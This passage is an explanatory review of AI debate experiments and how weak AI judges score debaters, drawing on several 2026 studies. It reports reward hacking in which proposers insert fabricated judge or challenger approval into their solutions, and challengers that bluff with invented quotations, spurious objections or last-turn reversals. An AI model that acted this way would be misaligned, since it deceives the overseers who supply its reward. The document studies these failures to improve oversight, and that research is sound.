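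The rows in which the proposer chooses already assume that every liar ends on an uncheckable leaf, so liars cannot make those figures worse. They can lower the 75% credence, because the proposer writes the steps even though the challenger picks which one to dispute. If the organisers start ruling for the proposer, liars will learn to put each falsehood in a step the judge cannot check. Once all of them do, the share of false claims that end on an uncheckable leaf rises from 20% to 100%, and the credence falls to 37.5%. The organisers should then pay for the check, regardless of which mistake is worse.

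## What experiments show about judges who cannot check

The calculations so far assume that debaters learn to exploit a judge who has to guess, and that an opponent can stop this only by showing the judge something checkable. Several 2026 experiments bear on both assumptions. Nearly all used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could see when a debater won with a wrong answer.

### Training against a weaker judge

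The experiment closest to how AI companies train their models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another AI model supplies the reward. The judge supplying the reward here was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not itself trained. It saw the whole problem and the whole solution but lacked skill, solving about two thirds of the problems on its own.

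The proposer writes a solution, and a challenger, which is the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique. The judge then votes eight times, and each vote must name one of them as the winner, so it cannot answer "I can't tell". Each debater receives its share of the votes. If six votes go to the proposer, the payoffs are 0.75 and 0.25, or +0.5 and −0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. An even split works like a tie. The rule resembles the proportional payoff, but it uses the share of votes instead of the judge's credence. A judge that thinks a solution is 70% likely to be right might vote for it all eight times, which would give the proposer the full reward.

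The judge's instructions also set a burden of proof. If a solution relied on an advanced result without proving it, the judge had to call the solution incorrect. Nobody in the debate could search for anything, so the judge could not look up a theorem. Kenton and colleagues did not try the opposite default, so nobody knows how much this rule contributed to the results.

For comparison, they trained a proposer with no challenger. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to write made-up approval from the judge or the absent challenger into its solutions. It was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

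In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 through 9, in that order, to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The proposer answered 128, which is the number of possible sets of the first seven letters still on the pile, and would be right if letter 9 were always typed next. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon or could already have been typed. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the challenger, did not take part in that run.

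With a challenger, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a challenger and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. Developers who don't have the answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue. The comparison pools four debate runs and three runs without a challenger, but includes only one run trained on the correct answers.

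### The challenger exploits the judge too

The challenger restrained the proposer's judge hacking, but it also learned to hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy collapsed in those runs. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have kept the challenger from explaining subtle errors.

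Even with the limit, the challenger complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints rarely won a majority of the votes, but they sometimes won a few. A challenger that wins two of the eight votes gets −0.5 instead of −1. A losing debater can make the same kind of gain on an uncheckable leaf under the proportional payoff.

Payoffs also affected behavior more than instructions did. One version of the challenger's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. With that prompt, the challenger often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and the proposer went back to solving the problems.

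Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The challenger began to bluff, inventing quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Software that matches quotations could catch the invented ones. Letting the proposer reply also helped, bringing accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. A reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

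Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this behaviour because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the challenger to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt. The challenger may lie as long as the proposer's answers improve. Tolerating this is riskier when the judge cannot check the final claim, because the challenger's wins can teach the proposer to avoid true claims as well as false ones.

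Another team trained debaters on easier competition problems and reported its first results in July 2026. Kenton and colleagues, who discuss this as concurrent work, note that the proposer became more accurate while the challenger exploited the judge with spurious objections. The debaters were a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion, and the payoffs were zero-sum. The judge again had the full text but lacked skill. In four-turn debates, the judge began to reject many correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The challenger had learned to call a solution correct in its first reply and wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. Demski had warned in 2020 that debaters would save their worst statements for the end.

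The proposer's accuracy still rose, ending between that of a proposer trained without a challenger and one trained on the correct answers. The judge chose among three verdicts. The team wondered whether a different specification would have reduced the hacking, but reported no comparison. The results came from a single random seed.

### Picking the best of many arguments

In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, used a substitute for training that takes fewer resources. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then selected the arguments that a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, found most convincing. This selection imitates the direction in which training would push the debaters, but not how far.

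The judge answered with one word, yes or no, and the proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes". This is almost exactly the proportional rule, under which a judge with no idea which answer is right gives each side 0.5. The judge had to answer without reasoning, so it lacked time as well as skill.

The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and Sonnet had solved each of them in at most 60% of attempts. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Adding a challenger removed the harmful effect in programming. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further in programming and on the puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs.

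Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference. In a follow-up analysis posted under the study, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while selecting the harshest ones added little except in programming debates with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from less noisy scores rather than from an adversary that looks for a fatal flaw. But the study used so few questions that it could have missed a modest effect. Kenton and colleagues found that challengers not trained alongside the proposer were no better than having no challenger. A proposer in a long training run has more time to learn what a fixed challenger overlooks.

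One programming question shows how little the judge was checking. The task was to find the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point on N arms of length M that meet at a centre. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. Two critiques tested the formula on two arms of length 1, where it gives 6. One critique also calculated 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The other calculated 4, and the judge gave it no chance. The true figure is 5, since the walker takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. Both critiques were wrong, as a short simulation would have shown, and the judge's credence depended on which mistake it read.

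### Judges that repeat instead of checking

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at what judges do with a critique. They didn't train any models, so there were no payoffs. A strong model answers a question, and a second copy of it agrees or disagrees with the answer. A weaker model from the same family sees the full problem and must judge the answer "correct" or "incorrect", with a confidence from 50% to 100%. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the first model argues for its answer without a second copy to challenge it.

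The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts and give the share of right verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Score, consultancy | Score, debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
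| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.77 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.69 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.78 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the challenger is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats a critique as a claim to check. The judges in the last two pairs tended to summarise the critique instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair also halved to about seven points.

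In June the team added mathematics and described the result as a capability threshold. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports gains in five of eight combinations of models and subject. The threshold varies by subject, since the gpt-oss judge gained from debate in mathematics but not in code. In mathematics, though, the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, so debate may merely have avoided the harm done by a one-sided argument.

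Judges above the threshold also relied on the challenger. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 88% when the challenger was right and 47% when the challenger was wrong. The wrong critiques probably came from harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was rubber-stamping much of the time. Even a capable judge can do little else on a leaf it cannot check, so their second condition fails and their results give no reason to expect debate to help there.

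DeepMind found that a weaker judge gained more from an extra turn, which seems to conflict with this. But DeepMind's weak judge was a fairly capable model with its reasoning switched off, and the debaters knew far more mathematics than it did. Elasky and colleagues also differ from Arcadia on rebuttals. They found that removing rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that debate helped. Their challenger was free to agree with a correct answer, while Arcadia's was told to attack every solution, which gave the proposer more false objections to answer.

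An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako was less favorable to debate, which did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong. The team now plans to train debaters with a different payoff. If the debaters disagree, one wins and one loses. If they agree, both get 0, unless both are wrong, in which case both lose points. This payoff would discourage objections when the judge cannot check the final claim. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a challenger expects the judge to side with the proposer 70% of the time. The challenger then averages −0.4 by objecting. It gets 0 by agreeing, even if it knows the claim is false, because nobody will find out that both debaters were wrong.

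### Why a judge's accuracy can mislead

Most debate experiments report how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a training method. They imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI system says. In a quick test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right more than 90% of the time, even though the model would lose nothing by lying.

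A judge who is usually wrong can still give the proposer a reason to be right. Suppose 80% of a proposer's answers are right, and a harsh judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct only 42% of the time. But if the proposer scores +1 when an answer is accepted and −1 when it is rejected, right answers average −0.4 and wrong ones −0.8, so the proposer does better by being right. A judge who accepts everything would be correct 80% of the time but would give the proposer no such reason. The harsh judge's effect may explain how the proposer in the July training run improved while its judge got worse.

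Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the difference in score between arguing for the true answer and arguing for the false one:

score difference = log p_true − log p_false.

p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing a debater argue for it, and p_false is the corresponding probability for the false answer. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. They needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, both conversations are the same, so p_false is 1 − p_true and the measure again reflects how well the judge does.

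They tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and calculators for some debaters. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without hearing any arguments. The method requires questions with known answers, and it relies on models to imitate honest and dishonest debaters when asked.

A similar issue came up in the comments on Elasky's study. One reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges who say "correct" and "incorrect" equally often. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by saying "correct" half the time, but only 0.40 by saying it 90% of the time. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures, including Youden's J:

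J = P(accept | right answer) − P(accept | wrong answer).

J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 0 for a judge that guesses at random. With payoffs of +1 and −1, a right answer earns 2J more on average than a wrong one. For the larger Qwen pair on code, balanced accuracy was 14.3 points higher with debate than with consultancy, which raised J by 0.29 and the right answer's advantage by 0.57. The smaller pair showed no detectable change. Unlike the score difference, J compares right and wrong answers to different questions, and the wrong ones probably come from harder questions.

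### What the known answers hide

A better judge could usually solve a problem with a known answer from the text alone. The judges in all four studies lacked skill or time, but none lacked access to the evidence. A good challenger could reduce a hard problem to a small calculation, but it couldn't supply a fact from a locked server. Conveying the truth was difficult even in mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a challenger for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it learned slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

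In other experiments the judge did lack access to the material being debated. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a judge who couldn't read the text, as did the NYU study with human debaters. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that, with a fixed judge, consultancy got worse as the AI system became more capable, while debate held steady. But debate barely beat averaging the judge's own guesses over randomly masked images, and once the judges were trained, it was only about as good as consultancy. The opponent seems mostly to have limited how much the AI system could exploit the judge, without adding much knowledge.

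Language models may also be poor stand-ins for human judges. In a study by Carro and colleagues, the same debates that made human judges more accurate did not help weaker AI judges.

No published experiment appears to compare verdict rules directly. Guan and Hou trained debaters with scored probabilities but did not compare this with another rule. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a judge could declare a tie on questions where people disagree, but the tie was used for evaluation, not as a training reward. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Kenton and colleagues, who mention in one sentence that preliminary runs allowing draws did no better than training without a challenger. In the same sentence, they discuss challengers that did not learn and conclude that the challenger has to train alongside the proposer, but this doesn't explain the result for draws. Debaters may have learned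 to stall, or the judge may have called so many draws that the debaters had little to learn from.

The missing experiment would train identical debaters on questions with known answers, but hide from the judge a fact that some debates depend on. Each run would use a different rule for debates that end on that fact: a best guess by the judge, a tie, a ruling against the proposer, a scored probability, or random outside checks. Researchers would then compare how often debates end on the hidden fact, how accurate the proposer's first answers are, and how much more reward a debater gets over a whole debate by arguing for the truth.
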